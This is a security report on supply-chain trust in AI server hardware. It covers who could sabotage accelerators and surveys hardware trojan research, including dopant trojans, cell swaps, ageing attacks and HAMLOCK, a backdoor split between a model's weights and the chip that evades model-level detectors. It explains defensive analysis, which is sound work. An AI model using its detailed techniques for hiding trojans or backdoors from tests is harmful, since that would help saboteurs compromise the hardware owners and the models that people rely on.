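# Supply-chain trust in AI hardware: who could sabotage it, and who must be trusted

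## The parties who make and handle an AI server, and what trusting them means

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, chips that perform the many multiplications needed to train and run modern AI models. One company designs the accelerator, a factory (often on another continent) fabricates it, and other firms supply the memory and the circuit board. Carriers, data-centre staff, repair technicians and recyclers handle the finished machine. Several of these parties could alter it so that it leaks data, computes wrongly or stops. Supply-chain trust, a subject within hardware security, concerns what each party could do and how engineers can design the machine so that fewer of them can do harm.

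Buyers rarely know every supplier behind their hardware. The trade magazine ICT Today (2026) reports that data-centre hardware involves dozens of suppliers and can be attacked at stages from component manufacture to daily operation. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford University research centre, 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had a limited or partial view of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people answered the survey behind the study, and their supply chains included software and data as well as machines, so the figure is only suggestive. Official guidance specific to AI data centres is still in development. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, describes draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), voluntary for private companies,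 that analyses threats and security gaps in purpose-built AI infrastructure.

### The parts of one machine

NVIDIA, which designs most of the accelerators in use, sells a rack called the NVL72 that holds 72 of its Blackwell-generation accelerators. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe its layout in *Part II* of a study of hardware for verifying how AI developers use their chips. A full rack has eighteen servers, which are flat trays that each hold four accelerators, two general-purpose processors and four network cards. This section uses one such tray as its example.

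The accelerator die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to it in the same package and hold the model while it runs. The package sits on a circuit board, whose metal tracks carry power and signals between the chips. A network card links the tray to other racks, and a separate set of switches connects it to the internet and to the storage where developers keep copies of their models. The board also holds a small computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which operators use to monitor and manage the machine remotely. The BMC has its own management network, separate from the other two networks.

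Nearly all of these parts run firmware, the low-level code that makes a device function. Firmware belongs on the list with the physical parts because a party can change it without altering the circuits. Much of it is stored in rewritable memory, and *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020) reports that many devices run it without first checking that it is genuine. Anyone who handles such a part on its way to the customer can therefore replace its firmware.

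### From design to disposal

The industry has no standard list of the stages in a chip's life, as Intel engineer Matthew Areno acknowledged at a NIST workshop in February 2024 (summarised in Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*). Even teams inside Intel had modelled threats so differently that they struggled to exchange results. Areno had by then proposed seven stages, which NIST adopted with small changes in a June 2025 white paper, CSWP 46, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025). The paper folds use into deployment and adds an end-of-life stage, which gives eight stages: concept, design, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning, deployment and use, and end of life. These stages describe a chip, but a server also goes through board assembly,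 shipping and repair, which all matter for what follows.

At the concept stage, before anyone has drawn a circuit, customers, planners and finance staff decide what the accelerator is for. The only threat Areno assigns to this stage is a disloyal insider.

In the design stage, engineers turn the idea into a circuit description with computer-aided design tools, which usually come from other companies. Areno warns that a corrupted tool could add circuitry to a design that otherwise behaves as expected, and many plug-ins for these tools carry no signature to show where they came from. During integration, engineers add ready-made blocks from third parties, because buying a proven block is cheaper than designing a new one. The designer therefore depends on several outside firms before any chip is made.

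Manufacturing adds more parties that must be trusted. NVIDIA is fabless, meaning it owns no chip factories and pays other companies to fabricate, assemble, test and package what it designs. NVIDIA (2026), in its *2026 Annual Report*, names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries, the factories that make chips from a finished design. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble, test and package the final products. Most of this chain is in Asia, though the company is expanding into the United States and Latin America. The chain also includes suppliers that the report does not name. NVIDIA buys some memory, substrates and components itself, but its suppliers procure most of the raw materials.

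Testers check each chip against its specification. At provisioning, staff load the data the chip needs to work, including generic code and secrets such as cryptographic keys. They also fix the chip's settings, often with tiny electrical fuses that allow or block access to its internal functions.

From here CSWP 46 goes straight to deployment, but an accelerator is of no use to anyone until an assembler has mounted it on a board. Areno's scheme has room for this step because his cycle repeats, once for the chip, once for the component and once for the whole system. What the chip maker regards as deployment is, for the board maker, a delivery of raw material. The board maker then begins a new round of integration, testing and provisioning, with a BMC, network cards and firmware from yet more suppliers. AI data centres depend on some components made in China, a dependence that IAPS's *Accelerating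 AI Data Center Security* treats as a lasting opening for supply-chain attacks. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.)

Shipping also happens more than once, as chips travel to equipment makers and servers travel on to customers. NVIDIA lists equipment manufacturers, system integrators and distributors among its direct buyers. Governments can add another stop. The *2026 Annual Report* explains that a US licence of February 2026 lets NVIDIA sell small numbers of its H200 accelerator to particular customers in China, provided the chips are first inspected in the United States. The inspection may improve confidence in what the customer receives, but it also gives more people physical access to the chips.

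Finally, the server reaches a data centre. The data centre's operator may be the company that owns the AI model, or a cloud provider that rents the server to that company. The difference matters because, with a cloud provider, the model owner's most valuable data are in another company's building. The operator has access to the server for years, far longer than any carrier does.

CSWP 46 has no separate stage for repair, which is a gap for AI hardware because large clusters break often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators. The run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, more than eight times a day, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Not every interruption requires a technician to open a machine, but they are frequent enough that repair technicians and spare-parts suppliers are routinely involved in keeping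 servers running.

The party that disposes of a server may become an unrecorded supplier of parts for another. Slides from an Intel presentation at NIST (2024) place the disposal of failed products under deployment, and CSWP 46 notes that discarded chips often end up in new hardware.

### Three things an attacker may want to break

Attackers have different goals, so the word "tampering" is too vague for deciding who could do it. Separating three security properties helps.

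The first is the confidentiality of the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Smith and Ingram (2025) describe two ways hardware can leak the weights in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A hardware trojan, a deliberate malicious change to a circuit, could extract information from inside an accelerator. An attacker with physical access can also monitor the connection between an accelerator and the rest of the machine. In 2021, researchers recovered entire neural networks from unencrypted traffic on such a connection.

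Correctness of results means that the machine computes what its software specifies. Smith and Ingram write that a trojan in an accelerator could corrupt a model or plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. They draw this from earlier literature and give no case of such a trojan in a commercial accelerator. The possibility is troubling mainly because the sabotage may go unnoticed. Developers would call a technician if a server crashed, but if a model were slightly less accurate, they might look for faults in the data.

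Availability means the machine works when its owner needs it. Attackers can compromise availability by stopping the server or by slowing it with delays and bottlenecks.

The three differ in how much hardware an attacker must reach. Petrie and Aarne observe that one compromised device may be enough to steal weights, while getting round a limit on how many chips a country may use could require changes to thousands or millions. Attacks on availability also need broad reach. Meta's figures show that one dead tray among thousands is routine, so a saboteur who wants to halt a training run for good must disable many machines at once, or the few switches on which many depend. For correctness, the amount of hardware depends on the workload. In training, accelerators constantly combine their results, so a single bad contributor could in principle affect everyone's results unless the software detects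 the error.

Defences also differ in what they protect against. Encryption can keep a thief who taps a wire from reading the weights, but it can't stop anyone from cutting the wire. Whom the owner must trust therefore depends on what the owner is trusting them to do.

### Trusted parties and breaking coalitions

In security engineering, a trusted party is one whose misbehaviour, alone or with others, could break a security property. The term describes the party's position in the system and, unlike the everyday word, implies no good opinion of it. A party is trustworthy if there is good reason to believe that it will behave. A foundry paid by a hostile intelligence service is untrustworthy, but it is still a trusted party as long as the server contains its chips. The firm that paints the cabinet is not a trusted party, however honest it is, because nothing it does to the paint can expose the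 weights.

The distinction matters for spending as well as for vocabulary. Background checks, audits and certificates help show whether a party is trustworthy. NVIDIA, for example, uses suppliers with certificates from the International Organization for Standardization for fabrication, assembly, quality control and testing. These certificates may be excellent reasons to expect good work, but they don't change a supplier's ability to sabotage the chip. Changing that ability requires changing the machine or the way people make it.

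Two more terms make it possible to say precisely what has changed. Take one property, say the confidentiality of weights, and consider every group of parties that could break it together. A breaking coalition is a smallest such group, in the sense that if any member dropped out the rest could no longer succeed. The trusted set for that property contains every party that belongs to at least one breaking coalition:

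trusted set = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ, where C₁ to Cₙ are all the breaking coalitions for the property.

The word "smallest" is necessary here. If the foundry can steal the weights by itself, then the foundry and the cabinet painter together can steal them too, so without "smallest" the painter would count as trusted.

Suppose an assembler could tap a server's memory alone, while a foundry could hide a leak in the chip only if the tester ignored it. The breaking coalitions are {assembler} and {foundry, tester}, so the trusted set has three members. It excludes the carrier, who can't help with either attack. Now suppose a defence makes the assembler's tap work only if the carrier switches it on. The coalition {assembler} becomes {assembler, carrier}, and the trusted set grows to four. The defence still makes an attack harder, because every attack now needs two companies to conspire, whereas before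 one was enough.

A design therefore requires less trust when it removes a breaking coalition or increases the number of parties who must collude in one. The number of trusted parties is a poorer guide to how much trust a design requires.

The size of the coalition needed to break a property can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten parties has a 1% chance of turning dishonest, independently of the others. If any one of them can break the property alone, it is at risk when at least one is dishonest, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If any two can break it together but none can alone, at least two must be dishonest, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. The risk falls by a factor of more than twenty, although all ten parties remain in the trusted set.

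That calculation assumes the parties are independent, which is less true of real supply chains. Two companies under one owner count as one party, and perhaps so do two companies under one government, if it can compel both. A chain whose factories are mostly in one region has fewer independent parties than companies. Areno lists insiders as a threat at every stage he describes, because a single employee with the right access can add a function or swap a component without the employer's knowledge. An outsider who breaks into the firm's design network gains much the same power. Trusting a foundry therefore means trusting its management, its staff and its computer security. How far a party will go also depends on whether it minds getting caught.

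### NIST's collusion scale

CSWP 46 comes closest to an official attempt to rank such groups. Rekhi and colleagues propose a five-step method. The analyst identifies what the adversary wants, names the threat, finds the stages where someone could carry it out, examines what happens when parties at different stages collude, and decides which stages to secure.

Their main example is the insertion of a trojan into a chip. They argue that three parties can do it: the designer, the integrator who combines the blocks, and the manufacturer. They rate the severity at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 when all three collude. It drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so the designer is the more dangerous of the two.

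This order reflects how well each party can hide a trojan. A trojan that almost never activates is hard to find, and designers know the circuit well enough to choose a very rare set of inputs as its trigger. A manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, where the addition is easier to detect. Rekhi and colleagues place the integrator between the two. They consider a larger conspiracy worse because more colluders insert more trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one trojan goes undetected.

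The white paper calls the scale linear, but it also states that the ratings are relative and do not measure by how much one conspiracy exceeds another, which would make the scale ordinal. One could replace 10, 8 and 6 with 10, 9 and 1 and lose nothing that the method has established. The ratings therefore do not show that dropping the designer helps twice as much as dropping the manufacturer, and averaging them would be a mistake. This matters at the fifth step, where the analyst is supposed to weigh security against cost, because a ranking can show which stage to secure first only if all stages cost the same to secure, and they do not. Rekhi and colleagues partly accept this limitation. They left the scale loose on purpose so that analysts can build finer ones, based for example on the time an attack takes or its chance of success. According to their summary of the NIST workshop the year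 before, Lok Yan of the US defence research agency DARPA set a stricter condition, that a security metric is meaningful only once the analyst has identified the assets, the uses and the threats.

Their second example supports this. It has the same hardware and companies as the trojan example but concerns a different security property, and the order of suspects reverses. The threat is theft of the chip's design despite logic obfuscation, a technique that locks the circuit so that it works only with a secret key. The designer is no longer a suspect, because it has nothing to steal from itself. Users and recyclers, who are harmless in the trojan example, become strong adversaries because they have a working chip to experiment on, and they become stronger still when they collude with a manufacturer who has seen many other designs.

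The scale was also not designed to show which groups are large enough to succeed. The full conspiracy's severity of 10 does not indicate whether the foundry needed accomplices. CSWP 46 cites work in which researchers inserted a trojan into a finished layout and demonstrated it in silicon, an attack that a manufacturer could carry out alone. An owner who reads 6 as "moderate" and thinks three companies are unlikely to conspire would therefore be wrongly reassured.

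Testers insert nothing, so they have no rating on the trojan scale, but Rekhi and colleagues call testing a security-critical stage that somebody must secure. The tester's honesty matters if an honest test would expose the foundry's trojan. The foundry then needs the tester to falsify the result, a form of attack on Areno's list, so the breaking coalition is {foundry, tester}. If the test would miss the trojan, the foundry can act alone and the tester's honesty makes no difference. Areno is pessimistic about testing because trying every possible input to a component is usually infeasible. A better test makes it harder for the foundry to succeed alone, but also gives it more reason to bribe the tester.

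The white paper is less convincing when it leaves the later stages out of the analysis. It states that nobody can insert a hardware trojan during provisioning, deployment or end of life. This is right for circuits inside the accelerator die, because adding transistors to finished, packaged silicon is not realistic. But a few lines earlier, before narrowing its example to the chip, the paper mentions circuit boards and firmware as possible locations for trojans, and both can be changed long after the chip is finished. For the deployment stage, Areno lists insiders, physical alteration in transit and the replacement of valid firmware, and he adds that alteration in transit can come after the most extensive tests are over. An attacker at this point has cruder methods available than the designer does, but the hardware is less likely to be inspected again.

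The scale ranks three parties involved in making one component, but an owner needs to ask the same question of everyone who makes or handles the server.

### Who could break an undefended server alone

The table below shows which parties could break each property of a server without defences. The weights are unencrypted in the server's memory and on its internal connections. Its parts run whatever firmware they contain. Nobody seals the case or examines the hardware beyond ordinary functional tests, and the server can reach the internet. "Yes" means that the party has enough access to break the property without knowing help from any other party in the table, not that any party has done so. The entries are judgements based on the kinds of access described above, and most have not been tested by experiment.

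Memory makers and packaging plants handle the parts through which all the weights pass, so they could corrupt or block the data. Their ability to steal weights is marked "doubtful" because memory has no network connection of its own, and a thief would have to get the copy out through some other component. Testers can let faulty chips through, which crudely harms results and reliability, but to steal weights they would need somebody else's trojan. Provisioning staff have three entries because they can load altered code along with the keys. A disposal firm receives the server too late to affect its work and can steal weights only if the owner left some behind. If the server has no internet connection, a foundry that wants the weights needs an accomplice on site to carry them out.

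Nine of the fourteen parties could break all three properties by themselves.

| Party | Confidentiality of weights | Correctness of results | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners and customers at the concept stage | No | No | No |
| Chip designer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers of design tools and ready-made circuit blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foundry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory maker | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
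| Packaging plant | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Chip tester | No | Yes, by passing faulty chips | Yes, by passing faulty chips |
| Provisioning staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makers of the BMC, the network card and their firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board assembler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carriers, warehouses and inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-centre operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repair technicians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
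| Disposal firm | Only if weights remain on the machine | No | No |

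## Malicious circuits added during chip design and fabrication

A hardware trojan usually consists of a trigger and a payload. The trigger activates the trojan, for instance when a particular pattern appears in the data. The payload does the damage, such as copying a secret key to an unprotected location, changing the result of a calculation or stopping the chip. Chip companies rely on tests after fabrication to catch errors, but *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) warns that an attacker can choose a trigger that those tests never set off. However, a trigger normally needs extra circuitry, which inspection or electrical measurement may reveal. A trojan without a trigger can be very small, but it is always active. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues presented this trade-off as the attacker's main problem.

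A trojan is easy to confuse with an honest mistake, because the two differ in intent, which an examination of the chip can't establish. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of one module of NVDLA, a small AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. The module receives the accelerator's configuration requests. It accepted all 31 requests sent to it without proof of authority, and 30 of them reached working parts of the accelerator (the other had an address that belongs to no part). The paper treats this as a weakness in one module, harmless if the rest of the chip filters requests first, and doesn't suggest that anyone planted it. But a saboteur on a design team might leave out this kind of check, and the resulting circuit would be identical.

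Counterfeits are a separate problem from trojans. *ToSHI*, a study by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues of chips assembled from several pieces of silicon, lists cloned, overproduced and substandard parts alongside trojans. A counterfeit misleads the buyer about a chip's origin or quality, but it need not contain any hidden function. A documented control feature, such as a remote shutdown described in the manual, is powerful but not hidden, so the owner can decide whether to accept it. The same circuit would be a trojan if its maker had concealed it. Even when the shutdown is documented, the owner must still trust whoever can operate it, because they can make the chip unavailable.

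### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose a trojan monitors one wire inside a chip and activates when the last 24 values on that wire match a chosen pattern of zeros and ones. If a tester feeds in random data that puts random values on the wire, each new value has about a 1 in 16.8 million (2²⁴) chance of completing the pattern. A test of 100,000 steps would have about a 0.6% chance of activating the trojan. A 99% chance would require about 77 million steps.

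A chip running at a billion steps a second completes 77 million steps in less than a tenth of a second, so the length of the pattern is only part of the explanation. The tester does not control the wire directly, and values deep inside a chip are rarely an even mix of zeros and ones. Suppose the wire carries a one only a tenth of the time, independently at each step, and the pattern is 24 ones in a row. The chance of a match falls to 1 in 10²⁴, so the average wait at a billion steps a second is about 30 million years. An attacker who knows the circuit well can look for a wire like this.

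Even with perfectly random values, the attacker can easily lengthen the trigger. Requiring another 24-bit pattern immediately after the original one raises the average wait to about 280 trillion steps, or a little over three days of testing for each chip. Adding 24 more bits raises it to about 150,000 years. Areno's view that testers cannot try every input rests on this kind of arithmetic.

A test can also activate a trojan without detecting it. If the payload copies a key into a register that the test never reads, the chip produces the correct outputs and passes.

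### What each party knows and can change

NIST ranks the designer above the manufacturer because of what each knows about the circuit. Suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks know a small part of the chip in detail.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The purpose of every signal, and which states are rare | Any part of the circuit description | Colleagues and automated checks may notice unexplained circuitry |
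| Supplier of circuit blocks | Its own block in full | Anything inside that block, in every chip that contains it | It may know little about the rest of the chip |
| Foundry | The complete layout, the test patterns and its own process | Shapes, materials and cells, after the designer's last check | It must find its target in the layout and fit the change around a finished design |

A supplier whose block handles encryption or memory traffic may not need to know much about the rest of the chip to reach sensitive data, because the data pass through that block.

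The foundry has the advantage of acting last. Vashistha and colleagues note that it receives the full layout and the test patterns, and runs a confidential process that the design house does not control. A saboteur can learn from the test patterns which behaviour the customer will check. The problem grows when a package contains several chips from different firms, as an AI accelerator with stacked memory does. The firm that combines them normally doesn't receive the layouts it would need to check them. Vashistha and colleagues found no universal standard for validating such parts and no independent body that validates them.

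At a chip factory, as elsewhere in the supply chain, the saboteur may be a single employee or an intruder. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker of this kind who alters design files on their way into production. Other staff would then manufacture the altered design in good faith.

### Three ways to sabotage a finished design

Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon, and the type of dopant determines how a transistor behaves. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), the extended version of a 2013 conference paper, describes a trojan made by changing dopants, without adding any circuitry. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the team reversed the dopant type in existing transistors and left every wiring layer unchanged.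 They argued that the trojan would not be detected by detailed optical inspection or by comparison with a golden reference, a chip known to be unaltered.

One of their targets was a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers to make secret keys. Becker (2013) explained in conference slides that the generator's final stage encrypts a counter, using two 128-bit registers that hold random values. If most of those bits are constants that an attacker knows, the output still looks random because the encryption scrambles it. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* quotes the researchers' claim that they could cut the randomness from 128 bits to any number they chose. The sabotaged design still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests. With 32 bits left,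 an attacker would need at most about 4.3 billion guesses to find a key, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for the full 128 bits.

This trojan has no trigger and is always active. The tests don't detect it because they check whether the numbers look random, and the numbers do. Becker and colleagues report that their other target was part of an encryption circuit built to resist attackers who try to infer secrets from its physical behaviour.

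The dopant attack disables parts of a circuit or fixes their output, while the attack in *A2* can change a chosen value at a moment the attacker chooses. A digital trigger that counts events needs memory to store the count. Yang and colleagues instead used capacitors that take a little charge from a nearby wire each time it switches between zero and one. The charge leaks away, so the capacitors fill only if the wire switches often enough in a short time. Once full, they force a storage element elsewhere in the chip to a value the attacker wants.

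Yang and colleagues targeted the element that records whether the processor is running in privileged mode. They connected the capacitors to a wire that software can control, so someone running an ordinary program could activate the trojan and take over the processor. The attack needs as little as one added gate, which the attacker can place in the gaps of an otherwise complete layout. It therefore largely avoids the trade-off between keeping a trojan small and keeping it hidden during tests.

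An attacker at a foundry has to modify someone else's finished design without breaking it. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) describes a method for doing this and demonstrates it in silicon. Physical chips are stronger evidence than simulations, which can omit effects that would stop the trojan or reveal it. A foundry acting alone might still want the designer's help to find where to insert the trojan, because a layout consists of shapes, without the names and comments that engineers use. The paper cites a method for "blind" insertion into finished layouts, so researchers are working on that obstacle too.

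### Exchanging one logic cell for another

Designers assemble most digital circuits from a library of standard cells, small ready-made layouts that each perform one logical function. A foundry could sabotage a chip by replacing one cell with another from the same library. This adds no extra cells, needs no unusual manufacturing step and leaves a layout made entirely of legitimate parts, so inspectors would have to compare the chip with its design to find the change.

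Dorschel and colleagues measured how often that comparison would fail. They used electron microscope images of four chips, made in processes that the industry labels 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (a smaller number means a newer process with finer features). An earlier team had published the images and had found trojans harder to detect in the 28 nm chip, but couldn't tell whether blurred images or the cells themselves were the cause.

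To separate these causes, Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell and recorded the positions of its vias, the vertical metal connections between layers. They then compared every pair of cells with equal widths but different functions, the only pairs a saboteur could usefully swap. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 (no vias match) to 1 (all vias match). The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older libraries and 0.5 for the 28 nm library. Five pairs in the 28 nm library scored exactly 1, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nm and none at 65 nm.

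Most of the closest pairs are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. Exchanging them reverses a decision in the circuit without moving any wires. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the part of Ibex, a small processor core, that checks whether a program may use a protected resource. Exchanging three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, was enough to make the check approve every request. Any program could then read secret keys or alter the startup code.

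The researchers never manufactured the altered processors; they reasoned from images of the same cells in other chips. No pair of cells in the 65 nm library matched perfectly, so their claim that the change is invisible is better supported for the 28 nm version. Their trojan has no trigger, and they concede that it would become obvious as soon as a program gained access it should not have. Adding a trigger would require swapping significantly more cells. They expect newer processes to be even more vulnerable, which would affect AI accelerators, whose features are much finer than 28 nm, but they have only one 28 nm library to support that trend.

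As a defence, the designer can avoid the nine types of cell that make up the indistinguishable pairs. In the 28 nm processor this added only 0.013% to the area, 0.047% to the delay and 0.022% to the power. An exchanged cell would then look different from the one in the design, and anyone who imaged the chip could find it. The foundry must still be trusted, because the defence works only if somebody inspects the chips, and Dorschel and colleagues assume an attacker who only exchanges cells. They say that no practical defence is feasible against a foundry with unrestricted control of the process.

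### A backdoor split between a model and a chip

A backdoored AI model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. An image classifier might recognise every road sign except those with a small red square in the corner. The entire mechanism is in the model's weights, so a defender can examine the model for it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) moved half of the mechanism into the hardware.

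The half that remains in the model changes at most three neurons, the units that compute a network's intermediate values. The attacker adjusts their weights to produce unusually high values when the pattern is present, but the model by itself still gives the right answer. A circuit in the accelerator monitors a few bits of those neurons' values, and when all of the values are high enough, another circuit inflates the score of the answer the attacker wants. The added circuitry can be so small because the model does the difficult part, which is recognising the pattern.

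Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on three image classifiers and four standard image datasets, marking images with a 3 × 3 pixel pattern. With the added circuit, the one-neuron version succeeded on 100% of the marked images and the three-neuron version on 93% to 100%. Without the circuit, at most 0.6% of the marked images received the attacker's answer. The changes to the weights also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, by up to 2.8 percentage points on ImageNet according to the results table (2.6 in the text) and by less than two points on the other datasets.

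The circuit for three neurons occupies about 100 square micrometres in a 45 nm process, at most 0.1% of the accelerator's area. It increased power use by 0.05% or less in two of the three accelerators and by up to 3.4% in the third, which had an unusually compact design that used little power to begin with.

HAMLOCK evaded every detector that the researchers tried, but some of these results are more informative than others. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which examine a model for signs of a backdoor, flagged none of the altered models. They also missed the conventional backdoor used for comparison, so their failure proves little about whether splitting the attack between the model and the circuit helps it evade detection. IBD-PSC and TED, which look for suspicious inputs with full access to the model, provide a clearer comparison. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between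 0.89 and 1 against the conventional backdoor but about 0.5 against HAMLOCK. This is expected, because they examined the model without the circuit, and the model alone was not misclassifying anything.

A buyer can run the detection methods STRIP and BBCaL on the complete machine because they need only inputs and outputs. Both performed close to guessing in most tests against the attack, and they did little better against the conventional backdoor. Retraining and pruning the model did not help much either. The one-neuron attack kept its 100% success rate, and the three-neuron attack's success rate never fell below 89%.

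Nobody has yet tested the hardware half in the same way. Amgain and colleagues designed the circuit with commercial tools and estimated its size and power, but they did not fabricate it. They argue that normal variation between chips would hide it from electrical measurements, but they ran no hardware detection tests. Their argument is plausible for a 0.05% increase in power but weaker for a 3.4% increase.

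### Arithmetic units that wear out early

HAMLOCK requires the attacker to know and alter the model. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the model. The attack targets the multiply-accumulate unit, the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An AI accelerator contains thousands of these units.

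An attacker can make a multiplier fail early by changing how its adders are wired. Transistors slow down with use, and one common type ages while its input is zero. In Heidary and Joardar's model, the stress on such a transistor depends on α·T, where α is the probability that its input is zero and T is the time in operation. Multipliers contain many small adders with three inputs, and because addition gives the same result in any order, an attacker can connect those inputs in any of six ways. Some connections concentrate the stress on a few transistors. If those are on the slowest route through the multiplier, the whole unit slows down sooner than it should. Eventually some results arrive too late for the chip's clock, and the unit outputs wrong numbers.

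The attack has no separate trigger, because the damage builds up with normal use. It changes only the connections and adds no circuitry, and a new chip passes its tests because it computes correctly.

Heidary and Joardar simulated the effect in a 22 nm process. After four years, rewiring the adders on the slowest route of an 8-bit multiplier added 29% to its delay in one common design and 48% in another, beyond natural ageing. Manufacturers leave spare time in each clock cycle to allow for wear, and the researchers assumed enough to cover four years of worst-case natural ageing. With every adder rewired, 16% of all possible inputs to an 8-bit multiplier and 35% of those to a 16-bit multiplier still produced errors after four years. Rewiring only the slowest route of the 8-bit multiplier caused errors for 3% of inputs.

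The effect on AI models varied widely. Image classifiers lost an average of 51 percentage points of accuracy after four years. The largest loss was 64 points according to the abstract, but 62 according to the results section. Heidary and Joardar tested only one transformer, a language model called BERT, which lost about 15 points. This smaller loss is more relevant to AI data centres, because current large language models are also transformers. BERT only had to choose between two answers, so Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder tasks, which they did not test.

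Accuracy stayed almost constant during the first years, until the delay exceeded the spare time. By then, much of the machine's useful life would have passed. An operator who noticed the errors could also slow the clock, which would restore correct results but reduce speed. For a large data centre, the attack may therefore threaten availability more than correctness.

### What carries over to data-centre accelerators

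HAMLOCK was designed to attack custom chips for small devices, not the accelerators in AI data centres. Amgain and colleagues exclude graphics processors (GPUs), the general-purpose accelerators that NVIDIA sells, from their scope. In their scenario, the customer hands a model to a hardware company, which alters the weights and builds a chip to run that model. Because one company does both jobs, the breaking coalition for correctness has a single member.

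A foundry that fabricates GPUs is in a much weaker position. It does not know which models the chips will run, and many of those models will not exist until long after fabrication. It also never handles the weights, which the model's developer loads later. The same neuron may run on different physical circuits from one job to the next, so a trojan in one circuit will not reliably receive the right values. Amgain and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get around this last problem by putting trojans in a few of the chip's processing units and using the software that prepares models for the chip to send the altered neurons there. They say this takes minimal effort, but they report no experiment on it, and it assumes the attacker controls the vendor's software as well as its hardware.

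An attack on a GPU would therefore require the foundry to work with someone who can change both the model and how it is compiled. A company that designs the accelerator and supplies its software, as NVIDIA does, is closer to being able to act alone, but it would still need a way to alter its customers' weights. The payload would also have to be different for a language model. Raising the score of one label is enough to fool an image classifier, but a language model produces long sequences of words, and nobody has shown what a comparably small circuit could make it do.

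The ageing attack transfers more easily, at least in theory. Every GPU contains multipliers, and Heidary and Joardar state that their method extends to GPUs. Either a foundry or the supplier of a ready-made arithmetic block could use it. But Heidary and Joardar simulated individual multipliers and small networks, and a modern GPU differs from their model in its manufacturing process, its circuits and the way it manages speed and voltage.

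An attacker who wants encryption keys does not need to know anything about the model. A machine that encrypts the traffic between its chips uses random numbers to create those keys. If the foundry has weakened the random number generator as Becker and colleagues described, anyone who records the encrypted traffic can guess the keys and read the weights. The trojan sends nothing out, so there is no suspicious transmission to detect. This attack requires a coalition of the foundry and an eavesdropper. Encryption still makes the attack harder, because without it the eavesdropper could succeed alone.

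GPUs also contain ordinary control processors, which have privilege checks like the ones defeated by the attacks in *A2* and on Ibex. A trojan in one of these processors could give one program access to another's data, whatever model is running. The attacker must be able to run a program on the machine, but any customer of a data centre that rents out its hardware can do that.

Disabling the chip may be easier still. An attacker can design a payload that stops the clock without knowing anything about the software, and can trigger it with a counter that runs out after a set period of use. The foundry is especially well placed for this attack because it makes every copy of a chip with the same masks, the stencils that define the circuits. Changing the masks therefore puts the trojan in all the machines that must fail together to halt a large training run. The trojan could probably be used only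 once, since such a failure would draw attention to everyone who had made the chip.

These attacks still depend on finding the right circuit to alter. Becker and colleagues, and later Dorschel and colleagues, knew the designs of the circuits they worked with, which were tiny compared with a GPU. A foundry would have to find the generator or the privilege check among a GPU's tens of billions of transistors, or recruit someone from the design team who knows where it is.

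### Whether anyone has found one

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial AI chip. In 2014, Becker and colleagues wrote that there were no reports of hardware trojans in practice in any kind of chip. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving AI accelerators, which doesn't rule out isolated cases, but they don't name any.

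They do cite two precedents from other hardware, which they call documented silicon backdoors. In the first, researchers found a hidden means of access in a military-grade programmable chip. This shows that such a function can exist in a product on sale, but it doesn't prove sabotage, since a manufacturer might build one for its own tests. The second precedent is weaker. Researchers defeated the protection on Cisco's startup hardware, which shows that it had a vulnerability but not that anyone planted it.

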